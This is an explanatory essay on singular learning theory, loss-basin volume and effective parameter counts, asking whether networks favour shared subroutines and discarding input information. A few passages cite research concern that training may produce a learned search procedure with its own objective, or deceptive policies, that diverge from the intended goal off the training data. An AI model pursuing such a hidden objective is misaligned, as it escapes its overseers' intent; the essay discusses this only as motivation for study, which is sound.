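# Reuse of shared subroutines and the breadth of loss basins in neural networks

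## What is a loss basin, and what does it mean to count effective parameters?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly makes the small change to the parameters that lowers the loss fastest.

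Many parameter settings of a large network fit its training data about equally well, and two such settings can work quite differently inside. For example, a network might have to add up both prices on receipts and scores in a game. It could use one subroutine for both kinds of addition, or two with separate parameters. A subroutine here is a part of the network that computes one definite thing. If both designs give the right sums, they have the same training loss. According to one family of arguments, training still tends to favor one design because it fills more of parameter space.

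### A network with two parameters

Suppose a network takes the brightness of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as input and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In every training image, $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, and the correct output is 3, so the squared-error loss is $(w_1-3)^2$. A solution is a setting of the weights with the lowest loss nearby, so every setting with $w_1=3$ is a solution, whatever the value of $w_2$. If we redefine $w_1$ as its difference from 3, the loss becomes $w_1^2$.

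Blank pixels occur in practice. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found several pixel positions that were blank in every image in their validation set of digits, so the weights attached to those positions had no effect on the network's behaviour on that set.

The basin of a solution is the region around it in which the loss stays below a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. Here it is a strip: $w_1$ must lie between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $w_2$ can run its whole range. If both parameters range from −1 to 1, the strip has area $4\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Had the second pixel mattered as much as the first, the loss would have been $w_1^2+w_2^2$ and the basin a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$. At a tolerance of 0.0001 the strip has area 0.04 and the disc about 0.0003, so one idle parameter makes the basin more than a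 hundred times larger. (Some writers use "basin" for the whole region from which gradient descent flows down to a solution. That region can have a different size.)

Without the limits of −1 and 1, the strip would be infinitely long. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, notes that sets of perfect solutions in real networks also generally extend to infinity, which makes their literal volume meaningless. Hebbar adds that weighting each point by its probability under the network's random initialization fixes this. Scherlis and Belrose measured volume this way for Pythia 31M, a small language model, and found about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance that a random initialization would behave almost identically to the trained network. Such probabilities are useful only for comparing solutions.

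### Free directions and the Hessian

A free direction is a way of changing the parameters that leaves the network's outputs on the data unchanged. In the pixel example, $w_2$ is a free direction. A free direction can also involve several parameters at once, and it can be curved. For example, if a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output unchanged.

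The usual tool for finding free directions is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the curvature in every direction. For the loss $w_1^2$, the curvature is 2 along $w_1$ and 0 along $w_2$. The rank of the Hessian is the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature, which is 1 here. At a solution, a free direction always has zero curvature, but a direction with zero curvature is not always free, as the examples below show.

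Directions that are not free differ in stiffness, meaning how fast the loss rises along them. If the loss were $100w_1^2$, the strip would be ten times narrower at every tolerance, but it would shrink at the same rate as the tolerance fell.

A change to the parameters can alter a network's outputs without changing its average loss, by improving the answer on one example and worsening it on another. This cannot happen at a perfect fit under squared error, because only one set of outputs gives zero loss. For networks that fit imperfectly, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ordinary loss with a "behavioral loss", the mean squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original. Parameter settings with zero behavioral loss give exactly the original outputs on the training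 data.

### From volume to a count

Write $V(\epsilon)$ for the volume of the basin at tolerance $\epsilon$. As the tolerance goes to zero the volume shrinks roughly as a power of it,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

sometimes with an extra factor that grows like a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe introduced it as part of singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which different parameters can give the same function. The version for the neighbourhood of one particular solution, which is the one that matters here, comes from Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They also give it a reading in bits: once the tolerance is small, halving it again costs about $\lambda$ further bits of precision in specifying the parameters. A lower coefficient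 means a basin that shrinks more slowly, and so a broader one.

When the loss is quadratic in some of the parameters and perfectly flat in the rest, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters in the quadratic part. Stiffness affects only the constant $c$. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gives the example of a loss that has ten variables but is a sum of eight squares, so two directions are free and $\lambda$ is 8/2. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves a result of the same form for polynomial neural networks. At well-behaved points, $\lambda$ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries (changes like the doubling and halving above).

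The effective parameter count is twice the learning coefficient $\lambda$. For Murfet's ten variables it is 8, the number of parameters that the solution constrains. The doubling also has a statistical reason. The Bayesian Information Criterion, a standard score for comparing models, penalizes each model by $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ per parameter after $n$ observations. Watanabe showed that for models with redundant parameters the correct total penalty is $\lambda\log n$, so $2\lambda$ replaces the parameter count.

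### Three one-line losses

If every loss were a sum of squares, we could count effective parameters by counting the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian. Three small examples show where this method works and where it fails.

| Loss | Basin volume $V(\epsilon)$ | Learning coefficient | Effective parameters | Hessian rank at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ free | $4\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
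| $w^4$ | $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | $4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\epsilon)\right)$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The first is the blank-pixel network. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 cuts the area by a factor of 10, so the exponent is 1/2 and only one of the two parameters is effective. The Hessian gives the correct count here.

The second example has a single parameter and no free direction, since any change to $w$ raises the loss. But the loss rises so slowly near zero that the curvature there is zero. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 narrows the basin by a factor of only about 3.2. The effective count is half a parameter, which is possible because the count measures how fast the basin shrinks as the tolerance falls. A comment under the forum post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* generalizes the example to the loss $w^{2k}$, which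 has coefficient $1/(2k)$. For every $k$ above 1, the second derivative at the minimum is zero, so these basins all look equally flat if one checks only the Hessian, though their volumes differ a great deal.

The third loss arises when the two-weight chain has to output zero. The loss is zero whenever $w_1$ or $w_2$ is zero, whatever the value of the other, but moving a distance $t$ from the origin along both axes at once gives a loss of $t^4$. Every second derivative vanishes at the origin, so the Hessian there does not show this constraint. The basin is a cross whose arms get thinner away from the centre, and its area shrinks like $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ with a logarithmic correction. The correction makes the cross larger than the strip (an area of 0.22 against 0.04 at a tolerance of 0.0001), but the exponent is still 1/2, which corresponds to one constrained parameter.

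*Dead Directions* (2026) gives a single formula that covers all three, for a loss that is a product of powers $w_i^{2k_i}$. With probability spread evenly over the parameters, $\lambda$ is the smallest of the values $1/(2k_i)$, so it depends only on the highest power. For $w_1^4w_2^6$, which the forum comment leaves as an exercise, $\lambda$ is 1/6.

The exponent can also depend on the tolerance $\epsilon$. Bushnaq and colleagues use the loss $c^2w^2+w^4$ with a small $c$, such as 0.1. At tolerances well above 0.0001, the fourth power dominates, the basin has width about $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, and the effective count is 1/2. Well below 0.0001, the quadratic term dominates, the width is about $20\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and the count is 1. They therefore define the effective parameter count at a stated tolerance, using the slope of $\log V$ against $\log\epsilon$ there, but leave open how to choose the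 tolerance. This choice matters in practice as well as in theory, because trained networks never reach the limit of zero tolerance.

### Why a Bayesian learner favours a low count

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings, and reweights every setting by how well it predicts the data. After $n$ examples, a setting whose average loss exceeds the minimum by $L$ has its weight cut by a factor of about $e^{-nL}$. Settings with loss within roughly $1/n$ of the minimum keep most of their weight, and much worse ones keep almost none. The total weight around a solution is therefore close to the volume of its basin at tolerance $1/n$, which is about $c\,n^{-\lambda}$.

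When two solutions have equal loss, the logarithm of the odds between them grows as the difference in their learning coefficients times $\log n$ (Wang and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning*). If one has 8 effective parameters and the other 10, their coefficients are 4 and 5, and after $n = 1000$ examples the odds favour the first by about a thousand to one, ignoring constants. Having one fewer effective parameter multiplies a solution's odds by $\sqrt{n}$.

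The constants can matter at realistic dataset sizes. With 10,000 examples, saving one parameter gives a solution a 100-fold advantage. The solution would lose that advantage if one of its remaining directions were 10,000 times stiffer than the matching direction in the competing solution, or if several were moderately stiffer. The prior also matters. According to the full formula in *Dead Directions*, if the prior density falls to zero in proportion to $|w|$ at $w = 0$, the minimum of the loss $w^2$, the coefficient rises from 1/2 to 1.

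This argument favors simpler solutions only because they have more nearby parameter settings that work almost as well. That preference also helps on new data. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives Watanabe's result that, when the model can represent the truth exactly, the Bayesian learner's expected error on fresh data from the same source is about $\lambda/n$. The argument compares solutions of equal loss; when losses differ, the balance between fit and breadth shifts as data accumulate. Gradient descent is also not a Bayesian learner, and Wang and Murfet call the assumption that it finds the same solutions "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

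### The two claims

The reuse claim is that a network using one shared subroutine for several tasks constrains fewer parameters than a network with a separate copy for each task. Its basin is therefore larger, and training is more likely to end up there.

Hebbar's information-loss claim is that a network usually gains extra free directions if it discards the differences between some of its training inputs partway through its computation. Its solution therefore sits in a flatter region of the loss, and training should favour it for the same reason.

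Basin breadth and the effective parameter count both bear on whether training produces general mechanisms or collections of special-purpose rules. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that training is generally biased towards less complex algorithms, and so towards compressed ones when a task needs complicated behaviour. They imagine a network that has to find its way through one long maze. A general procedure for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn, so pressure towards short descriptions might yield a network that can solve any maze even though it trained on only one. A classifier trained on random noise would gain little from compression, since noise has no common structure. Their argument concerns description length, not basin volume. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*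 (2025) connects the two by proving that there is a way to encode data with a neural network in which the excess length depends on the local learning coefficient.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that the general mechanism may be a search procedure with its own objective, which matches the intended objective during training but departs from it elsewhere. A network built from narrow rules would fail differently on unfamiliar inputs, but one cannot tell the two apart from the training loss alone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher commenting on Hebbar's post, saw a similar reason to study basin flatness: if training favors flatter basins, flatness might reveal what sorts of policies training tends to find, including deceptive ones. Shah had seen some evidence that training favors flatter basins, but did not find it conclusive.

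## Why would one shared subroutine tie down fewer parameters than many separate ones?

The argument for reuse was originally about short descriptions. Besides the maze, Hubinger and colleagues give the example of chess, Go and shogi, where a single strategy, tree search guided by rules of thumb, works well from an enormous number of positions and is far shorter to describe than a table of moves.

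Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training might favour the shorter version. A network of limited size cannot hold a long list of special cases, so training it to perform well also favours compact methods. Engineers can add to this pressure by penalising large weights or making several parts of the network share weights. Some architectures also fit simple functions more readily than complicated ones, even without a penalty. But deep learning lacks one pressure that biological evolution had. Evolution selects DNA, which directs the growth of a brain, so the brain's design has to be encoded in the genome, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly.

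This does not explain why very large networks, which have room for the long list, would learn a shared subroutine instead. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the fewer parameters a method needs, the more are free to vary, so the method fills a larger volume of parameter space and training is more likely to find it. Wentworth then quotes Hubinger and colleagues and describes their argument as basically the same, although the quoted passage does not mention volume.

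When a system faces many kinds of problems, Wentworth expects this pressure to produce a few general pieces instead of many specialized ones. Some rules of thumb depend on the environment but hardly at all on the goal, so a system that pursues many goals in one environment can reuse them. For someone short of time, "find a gap in the calendar first" helps with planning meetings, holidays and trips to the cinema. Straight-line distance to the destination is a decent guide for a road trip between most pairs of places.

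Applied to subroutines, the argument has five steps:

1. Several tasks call for the same computation.
2. The network contains that computation once, and every task uses the same parameters for it.
3. The parameters that separate copies would have needed are free.
4. The solution with one copy therefore has a larger basin.
5. Training is likelier to end up in a larger basin.

The earlier steps of the argument rely on counting parameters, but the last step is a claim about training that only experiments can settle. Scherlis and Belrose call a version of this claim the "volume hypothesis". They found that overfit networks that generalize badly occupy smaller neighbourhoods, which is consistent with the claim.

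### Short programs and idle parameters

The counting is exact for computer programs. Suppose a machine reads a string of 100 random bits and stops reading when the program ends. A 20-bit program leaves the other 80 bits free, so $2^{80}$ strings begin with it. A 30-bit program leaves 70 free, so $2^{70}$ strings begin with it. A random string is therefore 1,024 times as likely to begin with the shorter program. Bushnaq (2025) points out in *From SLT to AIT* that if all strings of a fixed length are equally likely, short programs have an exponential advantage without any extra rule that rewards shortness.

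A short description of a neural network's function does not guarantee that any of its parameters are free, because a network has no mark where the program ends and after which the remaining parameters can take any value. For example, a single 10-by-10 matrix is a network that turns ten input numbers into ten output numbers. "Copy the input" is a very short description of one such matrix, whereas describing a matrix of random numbers requires a list of 100 entries. But if the training inputs are varied enough, fitting either function fixes all 100 parameters, so both have an effective parameter count of 100 and basins of the same size.

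So volume tracks description length only in architectures that can leave unneeded parameters unused. To connect the two, Bushnaq conjectures that a Bayesian learner using a neural network should predict about as well as any short, efficient program, up to a fixed overhead for translating programs into that network. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since a family of polynomials would also count as an architecture. It may hold for networks that can simulate a general-purpose computer. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can do so if they write out intermediate steps, but even for them Bushnaq found the proof harder than expected.

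The reuse claim doesn't need the general conjecture. It concerns one particular way of saving parameters, and for that we can count them directly.

### The ideal count for K tasks

Suppose $K$ tasks all need the same subroutine, which has $d$ parameters, and the network has room for $K$ copies, or $Kd$ parameters. Each task supplies an equal share of the training data. Giving every task its own copy constrains all $Kd$ parameters, while sharing one copy constrains only $d$ and leaves the other $(K-1)d$ free. If the loss is quadratic in the constrained parameters, the learning coefficient is $Kd/2$ with separate copies and $d/2$ with a shared one, so sharing divides the effective parameter count by $K$.

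If an adder has 10 parameters, the network that adds up prices on receipts and scores in a game constrains 20 parameters with two separate adders, but only 10 with a shared one. Each parameter saved multiplies the odds in favor of sharing by $\sqrt{n}$, so after 1,000 examples a Bayesian learner favors the shared adder by about $10^{15}$ to one, ignoring constants. If the network had to add ten kinds of thing, sharing would save 90 parameters, and the odds would be $10^{135}$ to one.

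These are best-case figures. They leave out the parameters needed to bring each task's inputs to the shared adder and carry the results back. We also assume that the leftover parameters are completely idle and that each task uses the adder only once per input. The figures also exclude stiffness, which works against sharing and which we can calculate.

### The cost of stiffness

The loss is an average over all the training data. A copy that serves only one task affects only that task's share of the average, so errors in it raise the loss more slowly than errors in a shared subroutine.

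Let $d=1$ and $K=2$, and suppose a parameter that is off by $w$ causes a squared error of $w^2$ on every example it handles. With separate copies, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}w_1^2+\frac{1}{2}w_2^2$. With a shared copy, it is $w_1^2$, and $w_2$ is free. The shared parameter has twice the curvature of a separate one, or $K$ times with $K$ tasks. If the loss can be at most 0.0001, the shared parameter has to stay within 0.01 of its best value. A separate parameter can be off by 0.014 if the other is exactly right, because half the data does not depend on it.

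Let $s$ be the width of a stiff direction in the shared solution, which is 0.02 in this example. Width is proportional to one over the square root of curvature, so each direction in the separate solution has width $s\sqrt{K}$. Let $W$ be the width of a free direction, meaning the whole range open to the parameter. If we treat the volume of a basin as the product of its widths, then

$$V_{\text{separate}} = (s\sqrt{K})^{Kd}, \qquad V_{\text{shared}} = s^{d}\,W^{(K-1)d}.$$

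Both are $d$-th powers, so the size of the subroutine does not affect which is larger. Sharing wins when $W^{K-1} > s^{K-1}K^{K/2}$, or

$$W > s\,K^{K/(2(K-1))}.$$

The right-hand side is slightly more than $s\sqrt{K}$, the width of a direction in the separate solution. A free direction has to be wider by some margin than the stiff direction it replaces, because the one remaining copy has become narrower.

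The table gives the threshold for three values of $K$. The last two columns use the loss above, with $d=1$ and parameters that range from −1 to 1, so $W=2$.

| Tasks $K$ | Sharing wins if $W$ exceeds | Sharing wins at tolerances below | Shared volume ÷ separate volume at tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2s$ | 0.25 | 50 |
| 10 | about $3.6s$ | about 0.077 | $10^{13}$ |
| 100 | about $10.2s$ | about 0.0095 | $10^{98}$ |

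For a subroutine with $d$ parameters, the ratio in the last column is raised to the power $d$. The threshold grows only slowly with the number of tasks, and a free direction in this example is 100 times as wide as $s$. So stiffness is a minor correction for equally common tasks unless the tolerance is loose.

Sharing has less of an advantage when one task is rare. If the second of two tasks supplies a fraction $p$ of the data, the same calculation shows that sharing gives the larger volume when $W > s/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The threshold is about $10s$ if the second task makes up 1% of the data, and about $100s$ if it makes up one example in 10,000. In the table's example, $100s$ is the full width of a free direction, so a separate copy for such a rare task is already so loosely constrained that replacing it with idle parameters adds no volume. The volume argument therefore gives little reason to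 expect a network to reuse a common subroutine for a very rare task, unless the tolerance is much smaller.

### How good is the product of widths?

Multiplying widths is exactly right for a Bayesian learner, which weights each parameter setting by $e^{-nL}$. When the loss $L$ is a sum with one term per parameter, this weight is a product with one factor per parameter.

For a basin with a fixed tolerance on the total loss, the product overstates the volume. Two separate parameters cannot both sit at the edges of their ranges, because their losses add up, so their basin is a disc inside the square that the product describes. With $d=1$ and $K=2$, using the disc lowers the threshold from $2s$ to about $1.57s$. With $d=10$ it falls to about $0.63s$. In larger subroutines the stiffness penalty largely cancels, because each separate parameter is $K$ times less stiff but $K$ times as many must fit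 within the same total tolerance. The thresholds in the table are therefore somewhat too high, which puts sharing at a disadvantage.

The penalty also depends on averaging over inputs. Bushnaq defines a basin more strictly, as all the parameter settings whose output probabilities stay close to a reference network's on every possible input. Under this definition, a separate copy's parameters can't vary more just because the copy is rarely used. Bushnaq then converts volume into a description length in bits, where a basin that fills one part in $2^{C}$ of parameter space has length $C$. If one copy of a subroutine takes $C$ bits, then $K$ separate copies take exactly $KC$ bits, and stiffness no longer appears in the formula.

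Suppose an adder has 10 parameters and each has to lie within a hundredth of its range. Specifying one adder then takes about 66 bits, and specifying ten separate adders takes about 660. Bushnaq proves that a Bayesian learner's total prediction error, over any number of examples, is at most the reference network's error, plus the number of bits needed to specify that network's parameters, plus a small allowance for the tolerance on each example. An architecture that could share the adder would therefore have a bound about 600 bits lower than one that could hold only separate copies. The bound holds even if the kind of inputs changes after training, which the standard results of singular learning theory do not cover.

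### Why the count wins at small tolerances

The stiff width $s$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, while the free width $W$ stays the same as the tolerance shrinks. Dividing the two volumes gives

$$\frac{V_{\text{shared}}}{V_{\text{separate}}} = \left(\frac{W}{s}\right)^{(K-1)d} K^{-Kd/2}.$$

The first factor comes from the number of free directions and grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks. The second factor is the whole effect of stiffness and does not depend on the tolerance. With two tasks and one parameter, stiffness halves the ratio at every tolerance, but the shared basin is still 5 times larger than the separate one at a tolerance of 0.01, 50 times larger at 0.0001 and 500 times larger at 0.000001.

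*Compressibility Measures Complexity* makes the same point in bits. At a tolerance of $2^{-8}$, specifying two constrained parameters takes 8 bits, and freeing one of them reduces this to 4. Curvature affects only an added constant.

But this reasoning assumes that moving along a free direction doesn't change the loss at all. Suppose the leftover parameter still slightly affects the outputs and adds $0.000001\,w_2^2$ to the loss. Down to a tolerance of 0.000001, it can take any value from −1 to 1 and behaves like a free parameter. At smaller tolerances, the loss constrains it, and the effective count of constrained parameters goes back up to two. The shared basin is then still 500 times larger, but its advantage stops growing. Leftover parameters in real networks are unlikely to have no effect at all, so the ideal count is a good guide only for a middle range of tolerances.

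### Should a network with many free directions be easy to shrink?

Ivan Vendrov objected in a comment on Wentworth's post that if training favours solutions that need few parameters, it should be possible to distil a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, into one with 10 to 100 times fewer. Distillation means training a small network to imitate a large one. In practice, Vendrov wrote, models shrink by perhaps a factor of two before their performance drops dramatically, so most of their parameters must be essential.

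The first of Bushnaq's two replies was that the argument does not predict a factor of ten, since a basin in which half the directions are completely flat is already very large. That is true, because if each free direction is 100 times as wide as a constrained one, freeing half of GPT-3's parameters makes the basin $10^{175\text{ billion}}$ times larger. But by the same arithmetic, a solution with nine tenths of its parameters free would have a far larger basin still, so the reply works only if no such solution exists at the same loss.

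Large language models might not have much spare capacity, because training gets as much performance as it can from a network of a given size, as Hubinger and colleagues note. Text contains a huge number of patterns, and GPT-3 had not learned all of them, so the parameters that a shared subroutine saves can be used to learn more patterns and lower the loss. The finished network would then be hard to shrink because it was already compact, much as a zip file barely shrinks if you zip it again. In that case, Vendrov's observation is evidence that large language models have little spare capacity, but it doesn't show how much they reuse subroutines.

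Bushnaq's second reply was that free directions need not line up with individual parameters, so a network with $p$ free directions may not have $p$ parameters that can be deleted. Suppose the loss is $(w_1+w_2-3)^2$ and training has found $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so this is a free direction. But setting $w_2$ alone to zero raises the loss from 0 to 4. To delete $w_2$ without raising the loss, $w_1$ must also move to 3. In other cases, no weight can be set to zero. If the two weights of the chain described earlier must multiply to 6, doubling one and halving the other is still free, but deleting either makes the output zero.

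An experiment by Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021), recounted in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, suggests how much the two ways of counting can differ. Adjusting 200 numbers was enough to adapt RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to a new task at 90% of the fully tuned model's performance. Those numbers are coordinates in a 200-dimensional slice through parameter space and need not correspond to 200 particular weights. But 200 is the number of directions needed to learn something new, and nobody has established how it relates to the number of directions that the original training constrained.

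This second reply does not defend the ideal count taken literally. In that count, the free directions do line up with individual parameters, because they are the weights of $K-1$ idle copies, and anyone could delete those without raising the loss. If most of GPT-3 consisted of idle copies, it would be easy to shrink.

### What recent compression results add

Work from 2025 and 2026 on pruning, which deletes parts of a network, broadly agrees with Vendrov's factor of two. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested three models that handle both images and text, applying a recovery procedure after pruning. The models kept 98–99% of their performance with 15% of parameters removed, and the drop was still small at 30%. At 45%, they kept between 84% and 90%. *1+1>2* (2025) combines pruning with low-rank approximation, which replaces a large matrix with a product of smaller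 ones. It reports that performance was largely maintained at 50% compression, but that fine-tuning cannot fully repair the damage from much heavier pruning.

Even these figures may overstate the small models' abilities, depending on the test. *UniComp* (2026) found that pruned and distilled models keep most of their scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions but get much worse at reasoning, following instructions and working in several languages. How a model is cut down also has a large effect. A model that lost the second half of its layers did substantially worse than one made narrower, though both went through the same distillation. That difference would be hard to explain if free directions were simply unused weights.

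Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, did consistently better than the other methods in *UniComp*, though it still reduced one model's performance on difficult reasoning and multilingual tasks. It is also a more natural test of the volume argument because it moves every parameter to the nearest point on a grid without deleting any. In a broad basin, the loss can stay low even when the grid is coarse.

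*Compressibility Measures Complexity* makes this quantitative with an approximate formula. For a network with $D$ parameters, the number of bits needed per parameter is about

$$\frac{\lambda}{D}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

At a tolerance of 0.0001, a network with every parameter constrained needs about 6.6 bits per parameter. If half its directions are free, it needs about 3.3, even if no single weight can be removed. Ideal sharing among ten tasks would reduce this to about 0.7. These figures are estimates because the derivation compares only the volumes of a grid cell and the basin. A cell with a small enough volume can still stick out of a long, thin basin, so a simple grid may need more bits.

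*Compressibility Measures Complexity* tested Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at many points during training. At each point, it reports the coarsest grid that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of grid levels needed rose linearly with the estimated learning coefficient ($R^2$ of 0.98). Randomly deleting attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, gave curves too ragged to compare with the coefficient, even after retraining. Deletion was therefore the poorer gauge of how much the network constrains its parameters, which gives some support to Bushnaq's second reply. But estimates of the coefficient for large networks may be systematically off, so we can't use the linear relationship to determine what fraction of a model's directions is free.

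### Small weights as an alternative explanation

Vendrov also doubted that volume was the right explanation. In what Vendrov called the standard account, large networks generalize because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Weight decay favours solutions whose weights have a small sum of squares, and those solutions need not have short descriptions.

Weight decay would also favour sharing. When one copy is shared, the weights of the idle copies can shrink to zero, so in the ideal count $K$ separate copies have $K$ times the sum of squares of the single copy. One can therefore reject the volume argument and still expect reuse. The two explanations differ for networks trained without weight decay, where only volume would favour the shared copy.

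Bushnaq suspected that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly the same thing, and Vendrov agreed that this would be a crux. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, has since proved a version of this for transformers that apply the same block of weights repeatedly and store each weight to a fixed precision. For complex functions, the smallest total weight that can compute a function approaches the length of its shortest program divided by the logarithm of that length. With fixed precision, every nonzero weight has a minimum size, so a small total means few nonzero weights. Specifying the position of each one takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of how many there are. By this formula, a function whose shortest program is a million bits long needs about 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size.

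The theorem links weight decay to short programs for at least one kind of network, but it covers only the network with the smallest total weight. The volume argument concerns how much of parameter space each solution fills, and its link to short programs is still a conjecture. In Musat's preliminary findings, a Bayesian learner's full distribution over weights seems unlikely to match a preference for short programs under common priors.

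## Why would discarding information about the input produce flat directions?

A network can also gain free directions by discarding information about its inputs. For example, a network that only has to detect cats in photographs can discard the colour of the sofa in an early layer. Two photographs that differ only in that colour then produce the same activations from that layer onwards. In May 2022 Hebbar, then a trainee under Evan Hubinger in SERI MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers, argued that discarding information in this way is the main cause of flat basins. Hebbar had first thought that simple circuits caused them directly.

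### Each input removes at most one dimension

Suppose a network has $N$ parameters, outputs a single number, and is trained on $k$ inputs. Requiring a particular output on one input gives one equation in $N$ unknowns. The parameter settings that satisfy it normally form a surface of $N-1$ dimensions. With three parameters, this surface is a sheet, and a second input adds another sheet that crosses the first along a line. Each further input removes at most one dimension, so the settings that give the right output on all $k$ inputs usually form a set of at least $N-k$ dimensions. A network with 100 parameters and 20 training inputs therefore normally has at least 80 free directions at a perfect fit, whatever it has learned.

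There are exceptions. Suppose the output on one input depends only on the distance from the point (−1, 0, 0), and the output on another only on the distance from (1, 0, 0). The surfaces are then spheres, which usually cross in a circle. If they only touch, they share a single point, which has dimension 0 instead of 1. Hebbar sets such cases aside because they take up no volume in parameter space.

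Earlier papers give versions of this count. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows that the set of perfect solutions usually has $N-k$ dimensions when parameters outnumber data points. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) gives $N-bk$ for networks with $b$ outputs per input. For a digit classifier with ten outputs, 1,000 images would remove 10,000 dimensions. The theorem assumes squared error and a smooth activation function, and it holds "generically", meaning that the data may first need an arbitrarily small change.

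If every solution had exactly $N-k$ free directions, that number couldn't explain why training reaches one solution rather than another. Hebbar's argument therefore depends on some solutions having more than $N-k$. These can occur where the surfaces for different inputs are parallel. Every point in parameter space lies on one surface for each input, so parallel surfaces through the same solution coincide. Satisfying one input's equation then also satisfies the other's, so the second input doesn't reduce the number of free directions.

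### Behavioural gradients and the Hessian

To detect parallel surfaces, Hebbar uses the behavioural gradient, the derivative of the network's output on one input with respect to all the parameters:

$$g_i = \nabla_\theta f(\theta, x_i).$$

It is a list of $N$ numbers, and it points at right angles to the surface for input $x_i$. Placing the $k$ gradients side by side as columns gives a matrix $G$. Its rank is the number of linearly independent gradients, meaning gradients that are not weighted sums of the others. The solution set then obeys

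$$\dim(\text{solution set}) \le N - \operatorname{rank}(G).$$

Moving along the solution set changes none of the outputs, so every direction within the set is at right angles to every gradient. The gradients span $\operatorname{rank}(G)$ dimensions, which leaves $N-\operatorname{rank}(G)$ for the solution set. In the blank-pixel network, the gradient is (1, 0) for every image, so twenty images give $G$ twenty identical columns and a rank of 1. This leaves one free direction, $w_2$.

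The transpose of $G$ is the Jacobian of the network's outputs. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses "functional dimension" to mean the highest rank this Jacobian reaches at points where the network is smooth. The Jacobian has the same rank as the empirical neural tangent kernel, a $k$-by-$k$ table of dot products between the gradients. Each entry measures how much a small step that raises the output on one input also raises the output on another.

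The gradients also determine the curvature of the loss. For the average squared error, with correct outputs $y_i$, the Hessian is

$$H = \frac{2}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\,g_i g_i^{\top} + (f_i-y_i)\,\nabla^2_\theta f_i\,\right].$$

At a perfect fit, every error $f_i-y_i$ is zero, so the second term vanishes and $H = \frac{2}{k}GG^{\top}$. This matrix has the same rank as $G$, so the loss has as many curved directions as there are independent gradients.

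Hebbar originally stated the equality for every local minimum. Spencer Becker-Kahn, another SERI MATS trainee, objected in the comments that the outputs can change while the loss stays constant, and Hebbar then limited the claim to perfect fits. One counterexample to the original claim is a network with a single parameter $w$ that outputs $w^2$ on a single input whose correct output is −1. The loss $(w^2+1)^2$ is lowest at $w=0$, where the output's gradient $2w$ is zero and $G$ has rank 0. But the curvature there is 4, because the remaining error contributes through the second term.

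Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. Hebbar handled this by treating the probabilities as the network's outputs. The usual classification loss also keeps falling as the weights grow, so its perfect solutions lie infinitely far away. Hebbar mostly ignored this case, but expected the dimension count to work much the same way, with directions of growth taking the place of points.

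### Inputs that share their activations

Up to this point the argument applies to any smooth function with adjustable parameters. Information loss comes in with layers. Pick a layer and divide the parameters into the earlier ones, which help compute the activations $a$ at that layer, and the later ones, which turn those activations into the output:

$$f(\theta,x) = h\big(a(x,\theta_{\text{early}}),\,\theta_{\text{late}}\big).$$

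If two inputs have identical activations at the layer, any change to a later parameter changes both outputs by the same amount, so the two gradients agree in every entry for a later parameter. The entries for earlier parameters can still differ. For example, if the layer computes $wx$ and $w=0$, the inputs 1 and 2 both give an activation of 0, but a small increase in $w$ changes the activation twice as much for the input 2 as for the input 1.

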